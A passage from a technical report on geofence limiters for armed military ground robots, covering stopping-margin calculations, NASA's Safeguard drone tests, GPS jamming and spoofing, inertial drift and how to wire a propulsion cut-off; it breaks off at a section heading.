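NASA calculates ε from an aircraft's speed, attitude, mass, lift and drag. For a ground vehicle, the margin is the sum of the distance it covers before the stop takes effect, its braking distance, and the possible error in its position:

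margin = (v·t + ½·r·t²) + (v + r·t)² / (2a) + e

Here v is the speed when the robot reaches the stop boundary, t is the delay, r is the acceleration during the delay, a is the braking deceleration and e is the position error. The formula includes r because a fault may have left the throttle wide open. The middle term is the braking distance, v²/(2a), with v replaced by the higher speed the robot has reached by the end of the delay.

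Suppose the robot is moving at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour), the delay is 0.6 seconds and the runaway acceleration is 2 m/s². During the delay the robot covers 6 + 0.36 = 6.4 metres and reaches 11.2 metres a second. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 11.2² / 8 = 15.7 metres to stop. Adding 5 metres of position error gives a margin of about 27 metres. A designer who left out the acceleration would get 23.5 metres, which could be 3.5 metres too short.

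In a square box with 200-metre sides, a 27-metre margin on every side leaves the robot a usable square with 146-metre sides, or 53 per cent of the area.

These inputs are assumptions, not measurements from a military robot. An army would have to measure them for each vehicle, with its heaviest load and on the worst surface it is likely to cross.

The delay includes the wait for the next position report, the calculation, the opening of the power switch and the time the brakes take to grip. The calculation alone can take up much of the delay on a cheap computer. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) reports an average of about 0.27 seconds for each boundary check on a small drone with a Raspberry Pi single-board computer. A robot moving at 10 metres a second travels 2.7 metres in that time.

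The figure for position error must be a limit that the receiver's error very rarely exceeds. If 5 metres covers only 95 per cent of readings, one reading in 20 is worse, and the robot could stop over the line even though everything worked. The figure must also include error in the boundary coordinates, since someone may have read them off an old map. On a robot 6 metres long with the antenna in the middle, the front bumper is 3 metres ahead of the position the limiter checks, and the 27-metre margin does not include that distance.

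### Without brakes

Cutting the power does not by itself apply the brakes. If the robot coasts, friction in its wheels or tracks and drag from the ground might slow it at 0.5 m/s². It would then need about 125 metres to stop from 11.2 m/s, and the margin would grow from 27 to about 137 metres. Margins that wide overlap in the 200-metre square, so no usable area is left at that speed.

The same formula gives these results at other speeds:

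| Speed | Margin with brakes | Usable square with brakes | Margin when coasting | Usable square when coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 8 m | 184 m | 17 m | 166 m |
| 5 m/s | 13 m | 174 m | 47 m | 106 m |
| 10 m/s | 27 m | 146 m | 137 m | None |
| 15 m/s | 47 m | 106 m | 277 m | None |

Stopping distance rises with the square of the speed, so a robot without brakes can still use the box if it moves slowly. The limiter then also acts as a speed limit. A coasting robot 60 metres from the nearest edge would lose power at about 6 metres a second, even if it were driving away from that edge. At the centre of the square, it would lose power at about 8.3 metres a second.

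The autonomy computer therefore needs the current margin, or it will keep triggering stops that look random to the operator. The limiter can send it the margin over a one-way wire. The planner can then bring the robot closer to an edge by slowing it down, because the margin shrinks as speed falls.

On a downhill slope, gravity works against the braking. A deceleration of 0.5 m/s² on level ground means that rolling resistance is about 5 per cent of the robot's weight. On a 3 per cent downhill slope, the robot would coast for about 300 metres after the delay. On slopes steeper than about 5 per cent, gravity exceeds rolling resistance and the robot speeds up after the power cut, so no margin is wide enough. A robot for hilly ground therefore needs brakes that engage when the power goes off. On a 20 per cent downhill slope, brakes that manage 4 m/s² on level ground would take about 31 metres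 to stop the robot, twice the distance on the level.

#### Direction of travel

The formula uses the robot's full speed, whatever its direction. Simulations by Dill and colleagues show that this is reasonable for a multi-rotor drone weighing about 10 pounds, which can change direction quickly and so could come down at nearly the same distance on any side after a power cut. It is less suited to a small fixed-wing aircraft, which could come down only within a fan-shaped area ahead of it.

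A ground robot cannot slide sideways, but a steering fault could turn it towards the edge, so it is safer to base the margin on its full speed than only on the part of that speed that points towards the edge. Using only that part would give more room in a narrow lane, but would leave a robot driving parallel to the edge with almost no braking margin if it turned outwards. Using the full speed reduces the usable space most in long, thin boxes. In the earlier example of a farm track inside a box 300 metres wide, a robot moving at 10 metres a second could use a strip 246 metres wide with brakes, but only 26 metres wide without them.

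#### How early to warn

If the warning factor is 2, the warning boundary for a robot with brakes travelling at 10 metres a second lies 54 metres from the edge. The robot covers the 27 metres from there to the stop boundary in 2.7 seconds. An autonomy computer that is still working can turn or brake the robot in that time. An operator watching four vehicles in turn may not look at this one for 45 seconds, and will usually be too late to intervene.

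A larger factor gives the operator more time to respond but shrinks the area free of warnings. To allow even 10 seconds at this speed, the warning would have to start 127 metres from the edge. That is more than half the width of the 200-metre box, so the robot would trigger the warning everywhere inside it. In small boxes the warning is therefore mainly for the autonomy computer.

### NASA's boundary flights of 2017

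NASA tested moving boundaries on small drones, not on armed ground robots. In September 2017, Young and colleagues reported flights of an eight-rotor drone carrying Safeguard at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. Many of the flights were close to buildings, where walls block or reflect satellite signals.

In one series of flights, the team disconnected Safeguard from the rest of the aircraft so that it only recorded its decisions. They flew the drone back and forth across the edge of a simple rectangle to take the device through all its states: safe, warning, terminate and violation. The analysis found no false alarms and no missed detections. As intended, the warnings came at different distances from the edge depending on the drone's speed.

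The result supports the geometry and the speed adjustment, but the paper does not report the number of crossings. Even 100 crossings without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. Since nothing stopped the drone in this series, it did not test whether the margin was wide enough for the drone to stop within it.

In a second scenario, the team drew a permitted rectangle along a street and placed several forbidden zones inside it, over buildings and road junctions. The drone's flight plan, about 200 metres long at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres a second, deliberately led into the forbidden zone at a junction. With everything working, Safeguard's warning made the drone halt and back away. It then tried to continue and had to back away twice more. On these attempts it flew more slowly and came closer to the zone before the warning.

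The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the autopilot did not respond to any commands, including the warning, and kept flying the drone towards the forbidden zone. Safeguard triggered an automatic landing at the stop boundary, and the drone did not enter the zone.

This is the 2017 test that most resembles a runaway, but the drone landed under power. The team often used a landing instead of a power cut to avoid wrecking aircraft. A 2015 prototype did disconnect the motors in flight on several types of rotorcraft. In 2017 the team still listed a better estimate of ε as future work, partly because wind can carry a falling drone further than the calculation allows. Slopes and slippery ground cause similar errors for ground vehicles, so a ground version would need its own stopping tests.

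### The critical volume of an aircraft

For an aircraft, height and vertical speed matter as well as distance from the edge. Afman, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot*, use the term "critical volume" for the part of the permitted airspace where a power cut is safe. They were designing a four-rotor drone that would follow the path of a thrown ball to give its cargo a few seconds of weightlessness.

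The paper defines the critical volume as the largest part of the geofenced space in which cutting the motors guarantees that the drone stays within the geofence. If the drone leaves the critical volume, a separate system cuts the power. A smaller, cone-shaped "nominal volume" inside it surrounds the planned path and serves as a warning boundary. If the drone leaves the nominal volume, it abandons the experiment and returns to the bottom of the path. The paper describes a design, and the team had not yet flown the weightless manoeuvre.

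The critical volume is smaller than the geofence and narrows towards the top, because a drone that loses power higher up travels further sideways before it lands. Without wind or air resistance, a drone moving sideways at 8 metres a second that loses power 30 metres up falls for about 2.5 seconds and lands 20 metres further on. From 120 metres up at the same speed, it lands 40 metres further on. A ceiling needs a margin too, because a drone climbing at 20 metres a second rises another 20 metres after its motors stop.

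The definition also leaves out the delay. Once the drone has left the critical volume, a power cut may no longer keep it inside the geofence. The designer therefore has to set the trigger point inside the edge of that volume, by the distance the drone can cover during the delay.

A ground robot also has a critical area, which can have an odd shape. Suppose the box contains a hillside that slopes down to the western edge at 1 in 10. For a robot without brakes, no point on that slope is safe, however far it is from the edge, because the robot would roll down and out of the box. On the flat ground to the east, the ordinary margin is enough. A limiter that uses only the polygon and the speed cannot distinguish the slope from the flat ground, so the person who draws the box has to leave out the slope or set the margin for the steepest ground in the box.

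### Forbidden zones inside the box

A commander may want a robot to use a large area but keep away from a farmhouse or a clinic within it. Vagal and colleagues distinguish keep-in geofences, which a vehicle may not leave, from keep-out geofences, which it may not enter, and call the combination a dual geofence. Safeguard works this way, with one permitted region and any number of forbidden ones. The limiter checks that the robot is inside the permitted region and outside every forbidden one, and applies the margin to every edge.

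A forbidden zone takes up more room than its own area because it needs a margin on every side. For a robot moving at 10 metres a second, a farmhouse plot of 20 by 20 metres in the middle of the 200-metre square needs a margin of 27 metres. The plot and its margin together occupy about 4,850 square metres, or 23 per cent of the usable area, and leave lanes 36 metres wide on each side. With two or three such plots, the margins may meet and cut the box in two. Vagal and colleagues raise the same concern about drones in cities, where overlapping buffers may make destinations unreachable.

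The more serious risk is a missing zone. If the authorised box fails to load, the robot has no permission to move and someone notices, but if one of six forbidden zones fails to load, the robot drives normally and has permission to enter the clinic that zone covers. The limiter should therefore store the box and all its zones as a single file and reject the whole file if the number of zones is wrong. Better still, whoever draws the box can leave a village at the side of the area outside it, so that the village needs no zone of its own.

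Software can draw the zones from a map, which saves time but carries the map's mistakes into the box. Vagal and colleagues computed 1,309 geofences from OpenStreetMap, a public map maintained by volunteers. They compared ordinary polygons drawn automatically with alpha shapes, outlines that software can fit more or less tightly around a set of points. The alpha shapes followed the real sites more closely but took one to two seconds longer to generate. The team judged the fit by laborious human inspection and called for tests in other regions. A tight outline leaves less margin if the map is wrong. In a war zone, people may be sheltering in a building that the map shows as a barn or omits.

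### Boxes that expire

Permission to enter an area can depend on the time. A road may be clear of civilians until noon, or friendly troops may move into a field at dusk. The database that Vagal and colleagues describe can store permitted operating times along with the coordinates.

The limiter needs a clock that the autonomy computer cannot change. Satellite signals provide the time, and a small internal clock can keep it during an outage. Time zone mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Ukraine is three hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time in summer, so if a planner means 18:00 local time and the limiter reads it as universal time, the box stays valid for three extra hours. The opposite mistake makes the box expire three hours early, possibly while the robot is carrying a casualty.

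What happens when the box expires must also be decided in advance. If the limiter cuts the power without warning, the robot may stop on the road that the troops are about to use, so it needs a warning early enough to leave. A robot 2 kilometres from the exit that travels at 5 metres a second needs 400 seconds, so the warning should come at least seven minutes before expiry. The limiter can calculate this from distance and speed, but it has no information about the route, and a winding track could double the time.

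### Boxes that move with a unit

A robot that carries supplies for a platoon might have a box that stays centred on the platoon as it advances. Moving geofences exist for drones. Vagal and colleagues mention spheres generated in real time around other aircraft, but their tests used sites from a map rather than a boundary that follows a unit.

A moving box makes the limiter depend on equipment outside the robot. Someone in the platoon has to carry a receiver, and a radio has to send its position to the limiter. In the worst case, the second receiver's error adds 5 metres to the margin. The boundary can also move towards the robot if the platoon turns back. If the platoon does so at 5 metres a second while the robot is still heading outwards at 10, the edge advances 17 metres during the 3.4 seconds the braked robot takes to stop. Together, these increase the margin from 27 to 49 metres, which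 leaves a usable square 102 metres wide in the 200-metre box.

Lost messages make this worse. If the platoon is moving at 5 metres a second and the latest update is 10 seconds old, the box is 50 metres from where it should be. Once the limiter has stopped the robot, the box keeps moving with the platoon until the robot is outside its hard boundary. A limiter that restores power only inside the box would not restart it there.

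False or mistaken updates are the greatest danger, because they change where the robot is allowed to go. A fixed box is checked before departure and stays the same all day, but when a box updates every second, any one of thousands of updates could wrongly place it over a village. The limiter can reduce this risk by rejecting any update that moves the box faster than the platoon could travel, and by keeping every moving box inside a larger fixed one.

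A series of fixed boxes avoids most of these problems. Before departure, the commander's staff draw one box for each stage of the advance, with overlaps where the robot can pass from one to the next, and a second person checks them all. The limiter needs only a short authenticated message to change to the next box, and it can block the change until the robot is in the overlap and at least the current margin inside the new box's edges. This suits a planned advance better than a retreat under fire, when the platoon may go somewhere no box covers.

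## What the limiter should do when satellite position is missing or false

The margins in the previous section allow for a receiver error of up to 5 metres. Near a front line, the error can be far larger, or the receiver may have no position. The limiter needs separate responses to a missing position, a degraded one, and one that looks precise but is false.

### What jamming and spoofing do to a position

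The receiver loses its position when it can no longer pick out the satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. In war the usual cause is jamming, which drowns them out with stronger radio noise. A tunnel or a torn antenna cable has the same effect. The limiter can detect the loss immediately, because the receiver either marks its messages as having no position or stops sending them.

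A position is degraded when the receiver can still calculate it, but with a large error. Weak jamming can cause this, and so can walls and trees that block some satellites and reflect the signals of others. Most receivers estimate their own error. Aircraft broadcast a similar estimate as a grade from 0 to 11. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, grade 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of its reported position, and grade 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles.

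When the satellite position is degraded, the limiter can replace the usual 5 metres in the margin formula with the receiver's error estimate. For a robot moving at 10 metres a second in the 200-metre square, an error of 40 metres widens the margin from 27 to 62 metres and cuts the usable square from 146 to 76 metres across. If the robot is already inside the wider margin, the limiter stops it.

Satellite positions can degrade without enemy interference. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes test flights of Safeguard, NASA's separate geofence for small drones. When the team moved its antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone, the position error fell by "approximately 500%". An error cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so this presumably means the error was five or six times larger on the tray.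 On a ground robot, a gun mount or a stack of crates could block the antennas' view of the sky in the same way.

Spoofing imitates satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. The receiver's own error estimate may stay small, so it gives the limiter no warning. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes "map shifts", in which an aircraft's position on the cockpit screen moves miles from its real path. *When GPS lies* (2026), on the Polish government's website, calls spoofing the most insidious form of interference because applications keep running normally with false data.

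A false position can make a geofence stop a vehicle wrongly or fail to stop it. Rental scooters in Poland slow down or brake when their position falls in a restricted zone, and gov.pl reports that interference has made them brake abruptly in permitted areas. Failing to stop a vehicle is more dangerous. Russian spoofing from the Kaliningrad region can make Ukrainian attack drones miscalculate their position and stray towards the Baltic states and Finland, according to Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026). A limiter using the same false position would register such a drone as being on its planned route and let it fly on.

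False signals can also carry the wrong time. In northern Poland, lorries have stopped because interference upset the clocks in their tachographs, the devices that record drivers' hours. If an authorised box has an expiry time, a false time could end the robot's permission early or extend it. The limiter should compare satellite time with its internal clock and treat any sudden difference as a sign of false signals.

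### How common interference is

Most public data on GPS interference comes from aviation. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks such incidents, told Hunt in an April 2026 interview that around 900 flights a day encounter interference. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) reports that Russian interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden from January to April 2025, and more than 27 per cent of the region's flights in April. EASA listed 43 affected blocks of airspace for the week to 25 November 2026, including those of Warsaw, Helsinki, Baghdad and Tehran.

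Spoofing is growing faster than jamming. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while reports of spoofing rose by 193 per cent. Some of the increase may come from crews reporting more incidents. Still, a limiter designed only for missing positions would address jamming but not the faster-growing problem of spoofing.

These rates do not apply directly to ground robots. An airliner at an altitude of 10 kilometres has a direct line of sight to transmitters more than 300 kilometres away, whereas hills and buildings shield a vehicle on the ground. But a military robot works much closer to the jammers than an airliner does. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, assumes that interference will persist for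 the foreseeable future.

The length of an outage matters for a limiter as much as the number of outages. On 9 November 2026, GPS disruption affected about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands, far from any front, for around twenty minutes (IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026)). Antena 3 reports that a cargo ship sailing between Gdańsk and the south of Gotland lost GPS for about 24 hours.

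### How far a robot can go without satellites

When the limiter loses its satellite position, it can cut the power at once, let the robot continue until the position returns, or let the robot continue for a limited time.

How long the limiter can let the robot run without a satellite position depends on the limiter's other sensors. If it has none, it has to time the cut-off as if the robot were heading straight for the nearest edge at top speed. A robot in the middle of the 200-metre square is 100 metres from the edge. If its top speed is 10 metres a second, it needs a margin of 27 metres, so the limiter must cut the power after about 7 seconds.

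Inertial sensors extend this considerably. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns. Starting from the last good position, the limiter adds up the accelerations to get the speed, and adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled. Any error in the accelerometer goes through both sums. If the accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the speed is wrong by b × t after t seconds, and the position is wrong by

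drift = ½bt²

Suppose b is 0.0098 m/s², one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After one minute the drift is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After five minutes it is ½ × 0.0098 × 300², or about 440 metres, which is 25 times as large.

An error of this size is easy to get. If the limiter's estimate of which way is down is wrong by 0.06 degrees, about a thousandth of gravity appears as forward acceleration. Gyroscope errors tilt this estimate further every second. A gyroscope error of 10 degrees an hour would by itself cause a position error of about 17 metres after one minute and more than 2 kilometres after five. The formula therefore underestimates the error for a limiter with poor gyroscopes.

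The limiter adds the drift to the position error in the margin formula, so the stop boundary moves inwards every second. For a robot with brakes moving at 10 metres a second in the 200-metre square, and good gyroscopes, the box shrinks like this:

| Time without satellites | Drift | Margin | Usable square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 27 m | 146 m |
| 30 seconds | 4 m | 31 m | 137 m |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | 45 m | 111 m |
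| 90 seconds | 40 m | 67 m | 66 m |
| 120 seconds | 71 m | 98 m | 5 m |
| 300 seconds | 441 m | 468 m | None |

The usable square disappears just after two minutes, and the limiter then stops the robot wherever it is. A robot near an edge has to stop sooner. Slowing down hardly helps, because the drift depends on time, not distance. At 2 metres a second, the usable square would last only about 15 seconds longer.

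Drift grows with the square of the time, so a better accelerometer that reduces b to a tenth makes the usable time only about three times as long, or a little over six minutes in this box. Lasting through the twenty-minute disruption over the Netherlands would require b to be about a hundredth of the value assumed here.

The error from sensors that count wheel or track turns grows with distance instead. If the count is wrong by 2 per cent, a robot that drives 3 kilometres in five minutes has an error of 60 metres along its path, compared with 441 metres from the accelerometer. The limiter still needs gyroscopes for direction, since a heading error of one degree shifts the calculated position 52 metres to one side over the same distance. The count also fails when wheels spin in mud or locked tracks slide downhill. In a slide, the sensors register no movement even though the robot may be leaving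 its box. Like the receiver, these sensors need their own wires to the limiter.

Wheel sensors can also detect when the robot has stopped, which lets the limiter reset its estimated speed to zero. If the robot halts for a few seconds every minute, accelerometer drift over five minutes of driving would be about 88 metres instead of 441.

When satellite positions return, the limiter should check them before using them, since spoofing may have replaced jamming. After a one-minute outage, a genuine position should lie within about 28 metres of the limiter's own estimate, allowing 18 metres for drift and 5 metres each for the receiver's error before and after the outage. The limiter should reject a position that is 300 metres away. Some receivers also fail to recover after leaving the affected area, a problem that EASA asks airlines to report, so the limiter may have to restart its receiver.

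### Stopping helps the jammer, and continuing removes the limit

Stopping at once is the easiest rule to build and to check, and it keeps the robot inside the hard boundary if the margin was right when the signal disappeared. But it lets an enemy halt every robot within range of one jammer and keep them standing in the open for as long as the jamming lasts. Where jamming is routine, crews would soon look for ways to bypass the limiter.

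If the robot carries on until the signal returns, it may complete its delivery, but nothing enforces the boundary during the outage. Outages are most common near the fighting, where commanders most need to know where an armed robot can go. Losing its position may also send the robot off its route. Interference can break the control link at the same time, as it did in Iran in January 2026, when spoofing of the GPS units in Starlink satellite terminals caused the terminals to lose 30 to 80 per cent of their data (Inside GNSS).

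These two rules put different people at risk, because a needless stop mainly harms the robot's own side, while a missed stop can harm anyone outside the box, including civilians who had no say in the mission. A unit waiting for ammunition therefore has a reason to prefer that the robot continue, even when stopping would carry less overall risk, so the commander should choose the rule when the box is drawn.

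Letting a robot continue for a limited time keeps short outages from stranding it, but an enemy who jams for longer than the limit still halts it. The robot has some choice about where it halts if the limiter sends the remaining time to the autonomy computer over a one-way wire. The planner can then head for a tree line or turn back towards the middle of the box, and in two minutes at 10 metres a second the robot can drive 1.2 kilometres.

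The shrinking box also gives the robot more time where there is more empty ground. A robot with the same accelerometer could continue for about 160 seconds on the centre line of the 300-metre-wide farm track box, and for more than seven minutes in the middle of an empty area 2 kilometres across. This makes the shrinking box a better general rule than a fixed time limit, which would be too long in a small box and too short in a large one. An immediate stop still makes sense for a robot carrying explosives past houses.

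A false position calls for more caution than a missing one. When the signal disappears, the limiter can start its inertial estimate from a recent good position. A false position may have gone undetected for some time, so that starting point may be wrong. After detecting one, the limiter should stop the robot unless it can go back to a position that another source confirmed.

### Safeguard's rule and the need for a second source

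Geuther and colleagues report that in NASA's 2020 tests, Safeguard used two GPS sources and immediately ordered a power cut if either failed or if the two diverged too far. The team was preparing for a drone competition with a flying area of 50 by 50 metres, where the outer boundary was about 27 metres away at its closest. A drone falling inside that boundary was preferable to one flying near people with a doubtful position, but a needless stop does more harm on a battlefield.

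Requiring both sources to work also makes needless stops more likely. If each source failed on one mission in 200, independently of the other, the 2020 rule would stop about one mission in 100. A rule that stopped the vehicle only when both sources failed would stop about one mission in 40,000, but the limiter could not check one source against the other whenever one was missing. The 2020 rule is stricter than the Safeguard patent, which can let a flight continue on one source.

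Two GPS sources protect against a faulty receiver but much less against an enemy. Jamming can remove both positions, which triggers a stop. Spoofing can give both receivers the same false position, so the device detects no divergence. Adding other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo, helps only partly because interference typically affects all of them together, according to gov.pl. In 48 flights lasting four hours in total, Geuther and colleagues cut the motors of two small drones. Both cuts were triggered by closeness to the boundary, so neither tested the rule for failed or diverging sources.

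An earlier version of Safeguard had a more independent second source of position data. Young and colleagues wrote in 2017 that satellite navigation alone "cannot guarantee" the accurate position a geofence needs. They used Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground that provides positions without GPS. They had yet to fly the system through GPS dropouts in rugged terrain.

Ground transmitters would suit a supply route behind friendly lines, but hills and rows of houses block their signals to a ground robot much sooner than to a drone. Somebody also has to survey and guard the transmitters, and an enemy can locate or jam their signals.

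#### Choosing when two positions disagree

When two position sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the limiter cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. The safe rule is to let the robot move only while both positions, each with its own margin, are inside the box. A third source would allow a majority vote, provided the two that agree do not share a fault.

The limiter also needs a threshold for how far the two positions can differ before it stops the robot, because two working sources never agree exactly. If each can be wrong by 5 metres, they can differ by 10 metres when neither is faulty. If the designer sets the threshold at 15 metres, a false satellite position can be up to 15 metres from the second source's position without causing a stop, and the second source can itself be 5 metres off. The margin must therefore allow for an error of 20 metres instead of 5. At 10 metres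 a second, this widens the margin from 27 to 42 metres and leaves a usable square 116 metres on a side.

Inertial sensors can be the second source for short periods. Over 10 seconds, the accelerometer in the earlier example drifts by only half a metre, so a satellite position that jumps by 100 metres is clearly false. EASA applies a similar test to aircraft data, flagging pairs of positions that would require a physically impossible speed. Errors that grow slowly are harder to catch, because inertial drift also makes the two positions diverge slowly.

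### Making the satellite position harder to block or fake

**Authenticated civil signals** carry a digital code that lets the receiver check that the navigation data came from a real satellite. Galileo offers this on its free civil service. The receiver holds no secret key, so an enemy can't extract one from a captured robot. But the code doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distances. Authentication therefore makes spoofing harder but does not rule it out, and it does nothing against jamming. To check the code, the limiter also needs a clock that is already roughly right.

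Encrypted military signals protect better against imitation, because only a receiver with the current secret key can use them. A strong enough jammer can still drown them out. The United States decides which allies may use the encrypted GPS signals. Somebody must also load and protect the keys for every receiver, which is a burden for an army that sends out thousands of cheap robots and expects to lose many of them. A read-only receiver must also get new keys through a connection that the autonomy computer cannot reach, such as a physical plug at the depot.

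A directional antenna combines several small antennas and reduces reception from the direction of the interference. It can keep a position available under jamming and help against false signals that all arrive from one direction, since real satellites are spread across the sky. It can suppress interference from only a limited number of directions at once, and it adds cost and bulk. Military users have had such antennas for years, but in civil aviation a European standards group has only just started to evaluate the options, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL.

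None of these measures gives the limiter a position when no satellite signal gets through. Airliners can then rely on high-grade inertial units and radio beacons on the ground. According to a presentation at a workshop held by the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO, 2026), this mix of sensors, especially the inertial units, makes aircraft navigation robust. A cheap ground robot has neither a high-grade inertial unit nor a network of beacons.

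### Robots built to drive without GPS

Armies increasingly want ground robots that do not need satellites. In C4ISRNET (2019), Brandon Tseng of the drone company Shield AI said that equipment heavily reliant on GPS cannot enter an area where GPS is unavailable. The DARPA vehicles at Fort Knox build their own maps from on-board sensors as they drive, according to Digi24. A limiter that depended on satellites would stop such a vehicle in the conditions the vehicle was designed for.

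A map that a robot builds as it drives shows where the robot is relative to its starting point and nearby obstacles, but a geofence uses latitude and longitude. To compare the two, someone has to determine the starting point's coordinates accurately, and errors then accumulate with distance. On a trip of 15 kilometres at 10 metres a second, the position estimate from the accelerometer in the earlier example would drift by about 11 kilometres.

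Terrain matching corrects this drift by comparing the robot's sensor readings with a stored map that has known coordinates. The Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision has presented a module that scans the ground with a laser and compares the result with a 3D model made beforehand (LB.ua's *Farsight Vision представила модуль який допомагає НРК орієнтуватися без GPS* (2026)). The company says the module can locate a robot after GPS is lost. It plans to offer automatic return over several kilometres by the end of 2026, and later over 30 to 40 kilometres. LB.ua doesn't give the module's accuracy, which a limiter would need to set its margin.

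Soldiers of Ukraine's Lava regiment report a longer run, in which their robot drove nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without operator intervention. They had first scanned the route with a laser to make a 3D model (UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026)). The run suggests that a robot can follow a prepared route without constant steering, but it does not establish how well the robot could locate itself off the route, where a runaway would be. Shelling, snow or a harvest can also change the ground after the scan, and a flat field may have no features to match to the model.

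The limiter cannot rely on the autonomy computer's position from such a system, because a matching error could then both cause the runaway and conceal it. The limiter can use that position to stop the robot earlier, but never to let it continue longer. For example, if the autonomy computer reports a position outside the box while the limiter's own estimate is inside, the limiter should stop the robot.

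A second terrain-matching unit, with its own laser and map, would preserve the separation but bring back much of the complex software that a limiter is meant to avoid. Simple code can reduce this problem by checking the unit's matches. The limiter would accept a match only if it fell within the possible drift of the inertial estimate, which would exclude a match to a similar-looking hill 2 kilometres away. A wrong match nearby could still pass, and the area in which the limiter accepts matches grows with every minute since the last good match.

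If no reliable position source is available, the limiter can enforce a cruder limit based on distance driven. A robot that has driven 2 kilometres cannot be more than 2 kilometres from its starting point. The limiter could count wheel turns and cut the power at a set total, with an allowance for sliding and stopping distance. This needs no satellites, map or compass, and an enemy cannot jam it by radio. But for a mission 15 kilometres into enemy territory, the limit would have to be at least 15 kilometres, and the robot could drive that whole distance in the wrong direction. Such a limit could keep the robot from reaching a town 30 kilometres away, but not from entering a village beside its route.

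## How propulsion is cut while the radio stays powered

A limiter can stop a robot and leave its radio working only if the motors and radio are wired separately. On an electric ground robot, a thick cable runs from the main battery to the motor controllers and on to the drive motors. A thinner cable, the service branch, splits off close to the battery and passes through a converter that lowers the voltage. It powers the radio, cameras, satellite receivers, autonomy computer and limiter.

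The cut-off switch belongs on the thick cable, between the split and the first motor controller. Opening it there stops all the drive motors without affecting the service branch. A switch between the battery and the split would also cut power to the radio. Some small robots have no split, because the radio draws its power from a regulator inside the motor controller. An army would have to rewire such a robot before adding a limiter.

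Even with a proper split, if both branches share a single battery, a short circuit in a motor cable can pull down the battery's voltage or blow the main fuse, and the radio then fails along with the motors. A small reserve battery on the service branch keeps the radio powered when this happens. A diode, which passes current in only one direction, lets the main battery feed the electronics but keeps the reserve from draining into the motors.

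Some energy remains on the motor side after the switch opens. The capacitors in a motor controller might hold 6 joules, which a motor drawing a kilowatt uses up in 6 milliseconds. But a 500-kilogram robot moving at 10 metres a second has 25,000 joules of kinetic energy. If the wheels drive the motors as generators with no battery connected to absorb the current, the voltage can rise high enough to damage the controllers. The designer can add a resistor on the motor side to turn the excess energy into heat.

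Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Athena*, describe a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot whose emergency-stop board cuts power only to the motors, so the computers and the Wi-Fi access point stay on. The board feeds the motors through transistor switches. The wire that enables these switches also runs through push buttons on the robot's arm, so pressing one cuts motor power even if the board's processor has crashed.

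### The US Army's 2019 kill switch

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a system that makes the cut in a different place. The US Army Research Laboratory wanted to fly several small drones at once at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Its rules required one safety observer and one operator for each drone, which was impractical for a swarm. The kill switch let one person disable any of eight drones, or all of them together. It had no position sensor and no boundary, so the operator had to decide when to use it.

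Each drone carried an "air unit" with its own battery, radio and microcontroller, separate from the drone's flight controller. When the air unit received a kill command, its relay opened and cut power to the flight controller. The relay was closed by default, so an air unit that lost its power or its radio link had no effect on the drone.

The ground station broadcast a heartbeat message 6.67 times a second, and each air unit answered with its number. If a unit missed 15 broadcasts in a row, or about 2.25 seconds, its light on the operator's panel went out. The heartbeat had no other function, so a drone that stopped receiving it kept flying.

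A revive command closed all the relays again. To restore only some drones, the operator left the kill switches on for the rest. The command still restored every drone briefly, until the operator released the revive switch and the system disabled the rest again. This hardly matters for a drone, because its flight controller restarts with the motors disarmed, but a faulty ground robot might drive off in that time. *Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation* (Uddin, Ahad and Kafi, 2023) describes a later design that handles sixteen drones and can wake them individually.

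The laboratory first tested all eight units on a bench, with indicator lights in place of the relays. The units carried out commands within a fraction of a second, but their confirmations sometimes reached the panel late because the station's radio missed some replies when several units transmitted at once.

Two field tests followed, each with three air units. In one, a drone stood on the ground 7 metres from the station with its rotors turning. The kill command cut power to the flight controller in a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 more seconds because the motor controllers had their own power supply. In the other, a truck carried an air unit to the far end of the field, 664 metres away. The heartbeat dropped out several times, for less than a few seconds each, until the team turned the station's antenna. The size of the field limited the test distance, as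 the radio's maker specified a range of 28 kilometres. The team did not test the switch in flight.

Marshall and Everson thought the 2.5-second delay was probably acceptable for their purpose. A ground robot that kept moving at 10 metres a second would travel 25 metres in that time, nearly all of the 27-metre margin in the earlier example. The Army's switch shut down the computer and left the motor controllers live, which is almost the reverse of a mobility cut-off. A relay for a flight controller carries far less current than one for motors, so it can be smaller and run cooler.

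### Devices that can make the cut

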